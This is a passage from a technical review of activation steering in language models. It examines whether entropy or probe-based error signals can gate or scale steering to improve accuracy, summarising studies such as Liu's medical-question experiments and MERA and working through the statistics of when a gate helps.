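Suppose a run has two steps. One entry of the hidden state is 4 at the first step, where the entropy is 0.6, and 2 at the second, where the entropy is 0.2. The entry's average is 3, so the corresponding entry of u is (0.6 × 1 − 0.2 × 1) / 0.8, or 0.5. Adding u therefore moves the entry toward its value at the more uncertain step.

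The researchers added twice this vector to the 16th layer for every generated token. The model then switched between the buttons more often, and words such as "variance" and "uncertainty" became common in its written reasoning. Raising the sampling temperature had almost no effect on the entropy of the choices. A control vector with the same entries in shuffled order had no effect, which is good evidence that the direction matters. Vectors from the button task also worked when the prompt described slot machines.

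More varied choices are not necessarily better. If the two buttons have average rewards of 95 and 105, always pressing the better one earns 105 per round on average, while choosing at random earns 100. Trying both buttons early in the task helps the model learn which is better, but later it mostly lowers the model's reward. If both buttons average 100, neither is better, so the increase in entropy can't make the model more accurate.

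*Language Models Can Coarsely Modulate Entropy Under Instruction*, from the ICML programme, separates uncertainty from accuracy even more clearly, because it gave open models a choice between two options with no correct answer. When told to be as certain or as uncertain as possible, several models shifted their entropy as requested, and more explicit instructions worked better. The researchers also found a direction in the models' activations that changed entropy without any such instruction.

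### Why control over uncertainty isn't control over accuracy

These experiments are evidence that steering along a direction in the hidden state can change a model's uncertainty. Whether this makes the model more accurate depends on which answer gains probability.

Steering along such a direction may also change whether the model answers. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) steered Gemma 3 27B, which could choose an answer or abstain. The abstention rate fell from 66.5% with the strongest steering toward low confidence to 7.0% with the strongest steering toward high confidence. On 1,000 questions, that would mean 595 more answers. If 40% of those additional answers were right, the model would give 238 more right answers and 357 more wrong ones.

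After a mistake, a model may be more likely to correct itself if its confidence is lower. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) added tags stating a level of certainty to the text of a model's solution. With a modified prompt, Phi-4 recovered from its error in 38.5% of continuations after a low-certainty tag, compared with 3.5% after a tag that stated 95% certainty. The tags changed the text rather than the activations, so this is only indirect evidence that steering a model toward higher confidence partway through a faulty solution could make the error harder to correct.

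A direction based on correctness labels targets accuracy more directly. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) fitted one on 200 TruthfulQA questions and tested it on the other 617. Correctness, measured by a simple keyword count, was 9.1 percentage points higher when steering along the direction than against it. For a random direction, the difference was −0.8 points. The USteer experiments have no random-direction control. Random steps of the same length, at the same layers, would show how much of USteer's gain comes from disturbing answers that were already close to changing.

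## If an error can be detected inside the model, can steering correct it?

Detecting an error doesn't guarantee that steering can correct it. On medical exam questions, a probe could partly recognise one kind of error, but none of 29 fixed steering settings reliably raised accuracy. On simpler tasks such as spam detection, a method that derives its edits from an error estimator removed up to 87% of the errors. When steering fails, the detector can still help a system decide which answers to withhold.

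### A detectable error in medical answers

*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical exam questions. The model answered each of 10,178 training questions ten times, reasoning before each answer. Liu labelled a wrong answer "overthinking" if it was longer than 200 tokens and the model had answered the same question correctly at least six times out of ten. For example, if the model got a question right eight times and wrong twice, both wrong answers would normally count as overthinking.

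In practice, overthinking means getting a question wrong that the model usually gets right, much like the errors in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*. It made up 31% of the model's wrong answers. The name suggests that too much reasoning causes the error, but length barely distinguishes these errors from others, since more than 99% of wrong answers were over 200 tokens long. Overthinking errors look like good candidates for steering, because the model can evidently reach the right answer.

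A probe on the hidden state at the end of each wrong answer distinguished overthinking from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, slightly above the 66.7% from always guessing "not overthinking". The paper's abstract describes 71.6% as balanced accuracy, which weights both groups equally, but the balanced accuracy was 62.3%. The probe recognised 90% of the other errors but only 34% of the overthinking. Another probe, which compared overthinking with correct answers, did better, at 81.5%.

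Both probes read finished answers. At the end of the question, before the model had written anything, balanced accuracy for recognising overthinking was 54.4%, compared with 50% for guessing, so most of the signal appears while the model is writing its answer.

### The 29 steering settings

Liu built steering vectors by subtracting the average hidden state of wrong answers from that of correct answers. In other settings, Liu used the probes' weights, vectors from the end of the question, several layers at once, or combinations of directions. Liu tested each setting on up to 1,273 new questions, and a typical edit was about 17% as long as the hidden state. The table gives some of the results.

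| Steering vector and strength | Change in accuracy, points | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched to the detected kind of error, 1.5 | −0.2 | 32.0% | 17.4% |
| Matched to the detected kind of error, 3.0 | +0.2 | 31.1% | 16.4% |
| From the end of the question, 1.5 | +1.6 | 34.7% | 16.4% |
| Overthinking probe's weights, 1.5 | +1.5 | 36.0% | 15.8% |
| Overthinking probe's weights, 3.0 | −3.8 | 33.7% | 22.4% |
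| Shared by all kinds of error, 1.5 | −12.1 | 28.2% | 33.7% |

The largest gain among the 29 settings was 1.8 points, and no gain was statistically significant. The paper summarises the results as a change of about zero, which understates the harm in seven settings that significantly reduced accuracy, before any correction for multiple tests. The worst setting steered along the direction shared by all kinds of error, which might have seemed the natural choice because it points from the average wrong answer toward the average correct one.

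The tests can't exclude a small benefit. The 95% confidence interval for the setting in the first row runs from −2.8 to +2.4 points. Liu argues that so many results near zero would be extremely unlikely if the true effect were 2.5 points or more. But Liu assumes that all the settings share one true effect, and a single setting could still have a benefit of a point or two.

Steering clearly changed the model's answers. In the first row, it corrected about 142 wrong answers and made about 144 correct ones wrong, so counting only the corrections would have made it look successful. Some of these changes may be random, since the program sampled tokens at a low temperature and unsteered accuracy ranged from 64.0% to 67.4% between runs.

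Other tests gave the same result. Nine settings on Qwen2.5-7B changed accuracy by between −0.9 and +0.8 points. On 300 science and mathematics questions from MMLU, matched steering made no net difference, and the shared direction lowered accuracy by 7.0 points. The same program raised Llama's refusals from 4 to as many as 9 of 50 borderline requests, so a broken program is unlikely to explain the result.

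### Letting the probe decide when to steer

Liu also tried using a probe to control steering. At each token, the probe estimated from the hidden state how likely the answer was to be correct, and the program steered only if that estimate was low. Another version varied the steering strength with the estimate instead. The table covers 300 questions.

| Rule | Accuracy | Answers corrected | Answers spoiled |
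|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 60.0% | – | – |
| Constant steering | 52.0% | 39 | 63 |
| Steer if the estimate is below 0.5 | 57.0% | 37 | 46 |
| Steer if the estimate is below 0.3 | 61.3% | 35 | 31 |
| Strength set by the estimate | 62.7% | 45 | 37 |
| Steer along the probe's weights if below 0.5 | 60.3% | 38 | 37 |

No gated or scaled version differed significantly from the unsteered model. The best one answered eight more questions correctly, which could easily be chance. Gating and scaling avoided much of the harm from constant steering, but perhaps only because they steered less. A random gate that steered equally often would have shown whether the probe's estimates mattered.

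The gate was also barely selective. The probe's estimate was below 0.5 at 93% of tokens and below 0.3 at 61%. Liu trained the probe on the last token of finished answers, so it was poorly calibrated on unfinished ones. The null result is good evidence against reusing a probe trained this way as a gate, but a probe trained on unfinished answers might do better.

### Entropy, the probe and repeated sampling

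The study also tested how well several signals separate wrong answers from right ones. The table gives AUROCs for held-out answers to training questions, sampled at temperature 0.8, and for answers to test questions, sampled at temperature 0.1.

| Signal | Training questions | Test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness probe, layer 21 | 0.716 | 0.610 |
| Entropy | 0.505 | 0.569 |
| Top-token probability | 0.505 | 0.567 |
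| Gap between the top two logits | 0.504 | 0.563 |
| Length of the hidden state, layer 31 | 0.510 | 0.506 |
| Length of the hidden state, layer 21 | 0.530 | 0.427 |

The probe beat entropy by 0.041 on the test questions (p = 0.009). This comparison favors the probe, because the entropy seems to come only from the last token of the answer. Mean entropy over the whole answer often works better and might have narrowed the gap. The probe dropped from 0.716 to 0.610, and Liu attributes most of that drop to the change in temperature.

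Agreement among ten sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.804, far above either signal, although the paper doesn't specify which questions this figure covers. The model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.635, but asking for it reduced the model's accuracy from 68.9% to 63.2%.

Sampling also corrected errors that steering couldn't. Taking the most common of ten answers raised test accuracy by 7.4 points, to 72.7%. This corrects overthinking errors almost by definition, since they occur on questions the model gets right at least six times in ten. Using the probe to pick one of the ten answers was slightly less accurate, at 70.7%. With three samples, picking with the probe was 70.6% accurate and voting 69.2%, a difference that could be due to chance.

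At least one of the ten answers was right for 94.2% of questions. Random guessing among five options would achieve this for 89% of questions, so the result is weak evidence that the model can nearly always produce the right answer.

### Why a detectable error might resist correction

Liu's main explanation is entanglement, meaning that the direction that marks the error overlaps with directions the model uses to work through the question. Steering along it therefore also disturbs the reasoning. A probe can still detect the error because it reads the hidden state without changing it.

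To measure the overlap, Liu averaged the steering vectors for three kinds of error to get a shared direction, then computed how much of each vector v lies outside it:

specificity = |v − part of v along the shared direction|² / |v|²

If the shared direction is (1, 0) and v is (0.94, 0.34), the specificity is 0.34², or about 0.12. The average in Llama was 0.119, so on average about 88% of each vector was shared. The direction for refusing requests, which did respond to steering, scored 0.999. Liu suggests that high specificity might predict which directions can be steered.

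That comparison is weak. The refusal direction wasn't part of the average that defines the shared direction, and in 4,096 dimensions almost any unrelated direction would score close to 1, whether or not it could be steered. When Liu included refusal in the average, its score fell to 0.851 and overthinking's rose to 0.335. The paper's shuffle test is also puzzling. Randomly relabelling the errors should make the three vectors almost identical and bring the specificity close to 0, but the reported average is 0.370.

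A more direct experiment removed the overthinking direction d from the hidden state at layer 16:

h̃ = h − (h · d) d

Accuracy fell by 3.6 points, as 131 answers went from wrong to right and 177 went from right to wrong. On a subset of 300 questions, removing ten random directions one at a time raised accuracy by an average of 0.3 points, while removing the overthinking direction lowered it by 3.9. This is fairly good evidence that the overthinking direction matters for answering the questions.

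This doesn't establish entanglement, though. Liu acknowledges that the overthinking direction may itself be necessary for correct reasoning. In that case, removing it would damage the reasoning directly, and there may be no separate error component to suppress. If the signals are only entangled, a more selective edit could in principle suppress the error and leave the reasoning intact.

Timing could also contribute, because the probe reads a finished answer and may detect the consequences of a mistake, such as a muddled explanation, rather than its cause. Steering the hidden state of an unfinished answer toward that of a finished, correct one wouldn't necessarily prevent the mistake. Vectors taken from the end of the question avoid this problem, but the signal there is very weak.

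### A learned edit that depends on the hidden state

Liu also trained a small neural network f to compute a different edit for each hidden state:

h̃ = h + f(h)

The network compresses the 4,096 entries of the hidden state to 64 numbers and expands them again. It was trained to move the states of overthinking answers toward the average state of correct answers, with a small penalty for moving the states of answers that were already correct. On the test questions, accuracy rose by 2.8 points, from 66.8% to 69.7% after rounding. The network corrected 140 answers and made 104 correct answers wrong (p = 0.025).

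Liu interprets this as a sign that the entanglement is only partial. But the gain comes from one comparison and is smaller than the 3.4-point range in unsteered accuracy between runs. The unsteered model reached 68.9% in another experiment that encoded the prompt slightly differently. The p-value accounts for random changes in both directions, so the gain may well be real, but a repeat could easily produce a smaller one.

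The network also roughly halved the distance between overthinking states and the average correct state, but the gain was modest. Moving a state closer to that average evidently does little to make the answer correct.

### MERA

*To Steer or Not to Steer?* (Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues, 2025) reported more success with a method called Mechanistic Error Reduction with Abstention (MERA). Abstention here means that the model answers without being steered.

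The researchers trained a linear estimator for each layer to predict the model's error, defined as 1 minus the probability it gives to the correct label. For a hidden state h, the predicted error is w · h. MERA then looks for the shortest edit v that brings the predicted error down to a threshold τ:

minimise |v|² subject to w · (h + v) ≤ τ

If w · h is already at or below τ, the shortest edit is zero. Otherwise the solution is

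v = ((τ − w · h) / |w|²) · w

Moving along w changes the prediction fastest, so any other direction would need a longer edit. Suppose w is (0.2, 0.1), h is (3, 2) and τ is 0.5. The predicted error is 0.8, which is 0.3 too high, and |w|² is 0.05. The edit is therefore −6 times w, or (−1.2, −0.6). The new state, (1.8, 1.4), has a predicted error of exactly 0.5. (A later formula in the paper has the sign reversed, so that it would steer only the states already below the threshold. This is presumably a misprint.)

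The estimator thus determines whether to steer, in which direction and how strongly, with stronger steering when the predicted error is larger. The formula lowers the predicted error, but Liu's results show that steering along a probe's weights may not lower the actual error.

### The calibration step and its guarantee

MERA therefore tests ten values of τ on a separate set of labelled questions. It accepts a value only if steering improves accuracy there by more than

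b = √(log(2K/δ) / (2N))

where K is the number of values tried, N is the number of questions and δ is the accepted risk of a false improvement. Among the accepted values, it uses the one with the largest gain. If none passes, MERA doesn't steer on that task.

The MERA paper sets δ to 0.01. With 250 calibration questions, b is 0.123, so MERA uses steering only if it improves accuracy by more than 12 points. MERA would need about 1,520 questions to accept an improvement of 5 points. Small gains like those from USteer or Liu's learned edit would usually fail this test.

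According to the paper, an accepted threshold has at least a 1 − δ probability, here 99%, of giving a real improvement. This guarantee assumes that calibration questions and future questions are drawn independently from the same source, so it no longer holds if users start asking a different kind of question. It covers only average accuracy on the calibrated task, so individual answers and the model's other abilities can still get worse, as Hedström and colleagues acknowledge.

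The margin may also be too small for the stated confidence. The formula is the standard one for quantities between 0 and 1, but steering can change the score on a question by −1, 0 or 1. The standard margin for that range is twice as wide.

### Where MERA helped

The researchers tested six small models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families on five datasets, with two ways of reading the model's answer. When accuracy rose, the score was the share of errors removed, so a rise from 60% to 80% scored 0.5. When accuracy fell, the score was minus the share of the original accuracy lost.

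| Dataset | Tests with a gain | Tests with no change | Tests with a loss | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Spam detection | 7 | 5 | 0 | 0.87 |
| Sentiment | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0.70 |
| MMLU, high school | 1 | 9 | 2 | 0.33 |
| MMLU, professional | 2 | 10 | 0 | 0.10 |

MERA had only two losses, of 0.01 each. Steering with a fixed strength was riskier. In several tests, steering along the weights of a probe trained to classify answers scored −1.00, meaning accuracy fell to zero. Steering along the error estimator's weights at a fixed strength changed little on most of the simpler tasks, so choosing the strength for each hidden state seems to matter.

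Some of MERA's gains may come from correcting a general preference for one label. Suppose 85% of messages are not spam, but a model labels half of all messages as spam at random. Steering the model to always answer "not spam" would raise its accuracy from 50% to 85%, for a score of 0.70, without identifying any spam. The paper notes that some of its datasets are highly imbalanced and suggests that using a measure other than accuracy might lead to more balanced steering.

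On the MMLU questions, MERA made no difference in 19 of 24 tests, which is close to what Liu found. The difference between the two studies may therefore have more to do with the task than the method. A spam label is one short choice, which an edit at that point can change directly. A medical answer depends on hundreds of tokens of reasoning and on knowledge the model may not have. The MERA paper suggests that similar answer options and the number of labels may also make MMLU harder to steer, and that a nonlinear estimator might do better.

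### When an answer can still change

Uncertainty might still indicate when steering can have an effect. *Are language models aware of the road not taken?* tested this on Llama-3.2-3B with four reasoning problems on which the model was uncertain. It used a method from *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024). The method stops an answer at each token, generates many new continuations and counts their final answers. If 30 of 100 continuations end in answer B, B has a probability of 0.3 at that token. The method is accurate but can take millions of tokens for one answer.

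To steer the model toward answer B, the researchers took the average hidden state of solutions that ended in B and subtracted the average for solutions that ended in another answer. They added this vector to the hidden states from a given token onward and generated ten continuations. They measured steering success as the share of continuations that ended in B minus the share expected without steering.

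In the main example, a bookseller makes a 10% profit on a book sold for 27.50, and the model has to find the percentage profit or loss at a price of 25.75. The model correctly worked out that the book had cost 25.00, which makes the answer a 3% profit. But at the 114th token it wrote "loss", and went on to answer "3% loss". Steering toward the correct answer worked fairly well before that token and almost never after it.

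Across positions in this example, steering success correlated with the correct answer's probability before steering (R = 0.57, both on a logarithmic scale). The paper describes this as a link between uncertainty and steerability, but the probability of one answer isn't the same as uncertainty. If the correct answer already had a probability of 0.99, the model would be nearly certain.

Position in the text could be a simpler explanation for the correlation. Starting later leaves fewer tokens to steer, and in this example the probability of the correct answer also drops late in the text, so the effect of steering and that probability could fall together even if neither affected the other. Still, it makes sense that steering has little effect once the model has written the wrong conclusion, because the later tokens have to be consistent with it.

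Predicting the final answers from the hidden state would find these points with less compute. A linear probe did this with an average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of 0.11, where 0 is perfect, compared with 0.19 for a probe that read the same text through a different model. The lower error suggests that the hidden state contains information about the model's own likely answer that the text alone doesn't contain. But the test tokens came from the same ten solutions as the training tokens, so the probe might do worse on new questions.

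### Signals that steering has worked

Internal signals can also help predict whether steering will have its intended effect. *Mechanistic Indicators of Steering Effectiveness in Large Language Models* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) steered two Gemma 2 models toward nine concepts, such as London, weddings and anger. The prompt was "I think", and two language models judged whether the text expressed the concept and remained coherent.

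One indicator was the branching factor, exp(H), where H is the entropy of the next-token distribution. It expresses entropy as a number of equally likely tokens, so an entropy of 0.94 nats corresponds to about 2.6 tokens. The branching factor rose with steering strength in one successful example but not in an unsuccessful one.

But a rise in entropy is ambiguous, because entropy doesn't depend on which token gains probability. It could rise just as much if steering toward London made a meaningless token more likely instead.

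The researchers therefore added a second indicator, which measures whether steering brings the model's distribution p closer to the distribution q obtained by decoding the steering vector itself:

difference = KL(p before steering, q) − KL(p after steering, q)

A positive value means the distribution has moved toward the concept. In two examples with almost the same branching factors, the one that moved toward the concept had a steering score of 0.22, and the other had a score of 0.11.

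A regression that combined these indicators with features of the attention patterns explained 47% of the variation in one judge's scores and 54% in the other's. Jafari and colleagues ensured that no individual run appeared in both the training and test sets, but runs with the same concept and a slightly different strength apparently could, which would make prediction easier. The combined result also doesn't show how much entropy contributes.

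*When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) used a harder test, with concepts its classifier had never seen. Its dataset has 1.4 million steered texts covering 150 concepts. The classifier used the spread of an edit's effects through the layers and the first tokens to predict how well steering would work. Its macro-F1 score, the average of the F1 scores for the different outcomes, was about 0.7. A system could use such a prediction to choose a steering strength without generating every text in full.

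### Moving an answer and correcting it

These experiments measure success by whether the model reaches a chosen target. In the bookseller example, the researchers knew that a 3% profit was right and built a vector for that answer. They could have built one for "2% loss" in the same way, and steering the model to that wrong answer would have counted as success. A deployed system has no known correct answer to use as a target, and if it had one, it could give that answer without steering.

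Concepts such as London also correspond to recognisable words, so a researcher can check whether the model has moved toward them. Liu decoded the overthinking direction and got unrelated tokens, such as "Knight" and "Engel", and a distribution over such tokens is not a useful target for checking whether an answer has become more accurate.

An uncertain model may be easy to steer toward any answer, right or wrong. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 five-option questions right, and steering switches half of its answers to another option at random. About 25 right answers become wrong. Of the 25 wrong answers that change, only about six become right, because just one of the four other options is correct. Steering would change many answers but reduce the number of right ones from 50 to about 31.

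An entropy gate can find points at which to steer, but steering there helps only if the vector favours the right answer more often than the wrong ones. Liu found no fixed vector that did so reliably for multi-step medical questions.

### Withholding the answer instead

Withholding a suspicious answer requires much less than correcting it. The detector only has to rank wrong answers as more suspicious than right ones. It doesn't have to supply a steering direction or identify the right answer, and it can run after the answer is finished, when the signal is strongest.

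On Liu's test questions, withholding the 30% of answers that the probe rated least likely to be right raised accuracy by 5.7 points, from 66.8% on all answers to 72.5% on the rest. The learned edit raised accuracy by 2.8 points without withholding any answers. Of the roughly 382 answers withheld, about 178 were wrong and 204 were right. Withholding the same number at random would have removed about 127 wrong ones. Withholding the low-rated answers is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least 1.15 times as much harm as a right answer does good, which is plausible for medical advice.

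Steering can also make the model itself abstain. Abstaining is more like refusal than reasoning, and models respond strongly to being steered toward it. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026), steering increased the number of questions the model declined to answer from 132 to 316 out of 400. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, steering toward low confidence shifted the model's confidence from the answer options to the option to abstain.

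Steering the model this way on every question can make it decline questions it could have answered. *Dr. No* (2026), a study of models that take both images and text, warns of this general bias toward refusal. Its method adjusts the steering strength for each question based on how active the model's abstention-related features are.

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* gives some evidence that selective steering works better for abstention. It tested three models on 4,000 questions from PopQA, a set of factual questions about entities, using a probe as a gate to decide when to steer toward "unknown". It set the strength of ungated steering so that both methods had the same unwanted effect on a comparison group of questions. Gated steering raised abstention on uncertain errors by 29 points for Llama, 25 for Qwen and 17 for Gemma, compared with 25, 12 and 15 points for ungated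 steering.

The probe was also better than first-token entropy at separating questions the models could answer from those they couldn't. But it flagged confident errors 21 to 32 points less often than uncertain ones, so a system that used it to decide when to abstain would still give many of its confident wrong answers.

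## When does an uncertainty signal add control, and when does it add noise?

An uncertainty signal adds control if it is high at the tokens where extra steering would help most, and if that benefit outweighs the harm from steering unevenly. A signal can detect errors well and still add no control, because steering may be unable to correct them. A weak signal can help very little. At the token-level AUROC of 0.517 that Obule measured, a gate would steer almost the same mix of right and wrong tokens as one that chose tokens at random.

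### The covariance condition

None of the steering studies gives this condition as a formula, but it follows from a short calculation. Eshraghi and colleagues describe the idea behind it, which is that if steering had the same effect at every token, it wouldn't matter which tokens received it.

Let B be the benefit of steering a token at a given strength, for instance the rise in the correct answer's log-probability. Static steering uses the strength α at every token. Uncertainty-scaled steering uses α + d, where d differs between tokens but averages zero. For small d, the average benefit changes by about

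Cov(d, B′) + ½ · mean(B″ · d²)

B′ is the slope, or how much a little more strength would help at that token. B″ is the curvature, which is negative if each increase in strength helps less than the one before. The covariance is positive if the rule adds strength where the slope is high and removes it where the slope is low.

Suppose α is 0.2, four tokens have slopes of 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5, and the curvature is −2 at each. A rule that uses strengths of 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1 gains 0.010 per token from the covariance and loses 0.005 to the curvature. If the signal ranked the tokens backwards, the rule would have a net loss of 0.015 per token. If it ranked them correctly but varied the strength twice as much (0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0), the gain and the loss would both be 0.020 and cancel out.

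The gain grows in proportion to the variation in steering strength, while the loss grows with its square, so a weak signal should change the strength only slightly. If the curvature is the same everywhere, the net gain at the best amount of variation is proportional to the square of the correlation between the signal and the slope. A signal with a correlation of 0.1 then gives at most 1% of the net gain from a perfect signal.

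A gate changes the strength by too much for this approximation, but it allows an exact comparison. If b is the benefit of steering a token at the fixed strength, a gate that steers a share p of the tokens has an average benefit of

p · mean(b) + Cov(m, b)

where m is 1 at steered tokens and 0 elsewhere. A random gate has a covariance of about zero, so the covariance is what the signal contributes. To beat steering every token, the gate must also skip tokens where steering would do more harm than good overall.

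Both formulas add up benefits token by token. They are only a rough guide during generation, because an edit also changes the text that follows.

### Why finding errors is not enough

The formulas depend on the benefit of steering, not the probability of an error. Suppose a signal perfectly identifies the two wrong tokens among ten. Steering helps by 1 unit at one of them, hurts by 1 unit at the other, and does nothing elsewhere. The covariance between the signal and the benefit is zero, so the signal is no more useful than a random gate.

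The condition is easier to meet when the signal measures the same thing that steering changes. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) trained a probe to predict, before the model starts answering, how often it gets a question right. The method then steers the model's stated confidence toward that prediction. If the probe predicts 40% and the model would state 90%, the difference gives the direction and approximate size of the correction. This reduced the calibration error of stated confidence by a factor of four to seven, but it did not make the model's answers more accurate.

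### How much uneven steering costs

The size of the loss depends on the curvature of the benefit as a function of steering strength. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) works out how token probabilities change with strength in a simplified model where each concept is a separate group of tokens. As steering toward a concept gets stronger, the probability of most tokens rises to a single peak and then falls, while the total probability of the target concept follows an S-shaped curve.

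The lower part of an S curve bends upward, so varying the steering strength there can raise the average even if the variation is random. In the upper part, the same variation lowers the average. The best static strength is usually where the average benefit stops rising and starts to fall, so random variation around it tends to do harm.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also found that the peak comes at different strengths in different contexts, and checked their predictions on eleven language models. This variation is a good theoretical reason to adapt the strength to the input, but it doesn't show that entropy indicates the right strength.

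Measured curves suggest that the loss is small at moderate strengths and larger beyond them. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three models at five strengths each, within the range where the text stayed fluent. Behaviour scores changed almost linearly with strength, so the curves had little curvature. In *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026), steering against overconfidence improved calibration up to a moderate strength in most settings, then the improvement levelled off or reversed. Neither result concerns factual accuracy, although Li and colleagues' scores for truthful and informative answers also rose and then fell.

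### What an AUROC means for a gate

If an uncertainty signal is normally distributed with the same spread for right and wrong tokens, an AUROC of 0.517 means that the two averages differ by only 0.06 standard deviations. Under the same assumptions, an AUROC of 0.804, which Liu measured for agreement among ten medical answers, means a difference of 1.2 standard deviations.

The table applies this to 1,000 tokens, 100 of them wrong, and a gate that steers 20% of the right ones, which is 180 tokens in every row. The spoiling ratio is the chance that steering spoils a right token divided by the chance that it corrects a wrong one. The last column gives the range of spoiling ratios in which the gate does better than both steering nothing and steering everything.

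| AUROC | Difference in standard deviations | Wrong tokens steered, out of 100 | Share of steered tokens that are wrong | Spoiling ratios at which the gate is best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | 0 | 20 | 10% | none |
| 0.517 | 0.06 | 22 | 11% | 0.11 to 0.12 |
| 0.700 | 0.74 | 46 | 20% | 0.08 to 0.26 |
| 0.804 | 1.21 | 64 | 26% | 0.05 to 0.36 |
| 0.900 | 1.81 | 83 | 32% | 0.02 to 0.46 |

For example, if steering corrects 20% of wrong tokens and spoils 4% of right ones, the ratio is 0.20. A gate with an AUROC of 0.804 would correct about 13 tokens and spoil about 7. With an AUROC of 0.517, it would correct about 4 and still spoil about 7, so it would be better not to steer at all.

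Real entropies are far from normally distributed, since most are close to zero, and the table assumes that steering works equally well at every wrong token. Sampling agreement, which has the AUROC of 0.804, needs several complete answers, so a rule that acts at each token can't use it. But the table shows roughly how good a token-level signal would have to be.

### Checking static steering first

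A researcher can test the parts of the condition one at a time, starting with whether static steering works at the chosen strength. If steering never corrects an answer, no signal can help. In an extreme case, *Detection Without Correction* (2026) steered seven models, from a 117-million-parameter GPT-2 to 7-billion-parameter models, along directions that a probe had used to detect hallucinations. Across 42 combinations of model and strength, steering corrected none of the hallucinated answers. The edits affected only one position in one layer, and the paper acknowledges that a broader intervention might have worked.

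Net accuracy doesn't show whether a gate could help. In one of Liu's settings, steering corrected about as many medical answers as it spoiled. A gate that could tell the two groups apart would produce a large gain there, but it couldn't improve a vector that changed no answers, even though the net accuracy would be about the same. A researcher should therefore count corrections separately and compare the count with that from a random vector of the same length.

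The static baseline also needs to use the strength that works best for it, chosen on separate questions. Otherwise, a scaled rule can outperform it simply because the rule's average strength is better. Obule's main comparison for Llama-2-7B lacked a static baseline tuned this way.

### Checking the signal on new data

The next check is whether the signal separates errors from correct outputs at the layer, token and time where the steering rule will use it. A signal can score well on finished answers, or on the data used to build it, and still fail this check.

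In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 probes and tested them on data increasingly unlike their training data. The table gives the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), where 0 is chance and 1 is ideal, for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over three test datasets. The middle column is for probes trained on a mixture of other datasets.

| Signal and answer length | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on a mixture of others | Trained on one different task |
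|---|---|---|---|
| Middle-layer probe, short answers | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| Top-layer probe, short answers | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Answer probability, short answers | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Middle-layer probe, long answers | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Top-layer probe, long answers | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Answer probability, long answers | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

On short answers, the middle-layer probe beat plain answer probability only when its training data came from the same dataset. Answer probability needs no training, so its score is the same in every column. On long answers, answer probability was no better than chance, and the probes were close to chance on unfamiliar data.

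These figures depend partly on the labels. The main results use an automatic measure of factual consistency. When a language model judged the short answers instead, the middle-layer probe's score fell less, from 0.68 on familiar data to 0.45 on a different task.

Stacey and colleagues found that simple probes still worked when they were trained and tested on the same dataset, so the hidden states still contain the information, but its form changes between datasets. Probes that averaged over all the tokens of an answer held up better than probes that read one token. A rule that has to act on the current token can't use this averaging, because the rest of the answer hasn't been generated yet.

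A threshold can fail on new data even if the uncertainty score still ranks tokens equally well. Suppose a gate steers 20% of correct tokens on the calibration data. If every score rises by half a standard deviation on new data, the AUROC stays the same, but the gate steers 37% of correct tokens.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a gate that failed in a similar way. The method steered Llama-3.3-70B toward honesty only at tokens whose hidden states fell on the wrong side of a decision boundary. Neutral tokens often fell on that side too, so the gate steered them. The model's MMLU score dropped by 16 points. The same method did much less harm when steering toward compassion, so a threshold that works for one vector may not work for another.

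### Checking the signal while steering is on

Steering changes the hidden states and probabilities used to compute the uncertainty signal, so a signal calibrated on the unsteered model may become inaccurate once steering takes effect.

*Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (Miao, Cho and Ungar, 2026) reports how inference-time intervention affects calibration. On RACE, a set of reading-comprehension questions, Mistral-7B's accuracy was 61.4% both with and without the intervention, but its expected calibration error rose from 3.2 to 12.0 percentage points. DeepSeek-7B's accuracy also stayed the same, while its calibration error rose from 4.4 to 16.6. A rule based on the model's confidence would therefore have received quite different inputs after steering.

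Inference-time intervention can also improve calibration. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations, it reduced Mistral's calibration error from 32.9 to 12.2 points, while accuracy fell from 81.2% to 74.4%. Miao and colleagues were comparing the intervention with their own method, so they may not have tuned it as well as its supporters would. But the changes are large and inconsistent, which is a good reason to measure calibration again with steering on.

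The problem is most direct when the steering vector targets confidence itself, as in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. A gate that used the same confidence signal would stop steering because steering had changed the signal, whether or not the answer had improved.

Eshraghi and colleagues dealt with a milder version of this problem by setting every gate's threshold while steering was active. If they had set the thresholds on unsteered text, the gates would have steered too few tokens, because steering changes the alignment that some of the gates measure.

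A rule that responds to its own effects is a feedback loop. Eshraghi and colleagues proved that CLABS is stable in a simplified linear model if its settings stay within certain limits. The proof assumes that steering reduces the error the gate responds to, so it doesn't cover a rule that steers harder at high entropy if steering raises entropy.

Suppose half of any excess entropy carries over to the next token, and the rule's extra steering adds another 0.3 nats for each nat of excess. An initial excess of 1 nat then totals 5 nats over the rest of the text, including the first token, compared with 2 nats without the rule. On mathematics problems, entropy usually falls to almost zero one token after a peak, so this feedback would probably be weak there, though other kinds of text might behave differently.

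### Checking that uncertain errors are correctable

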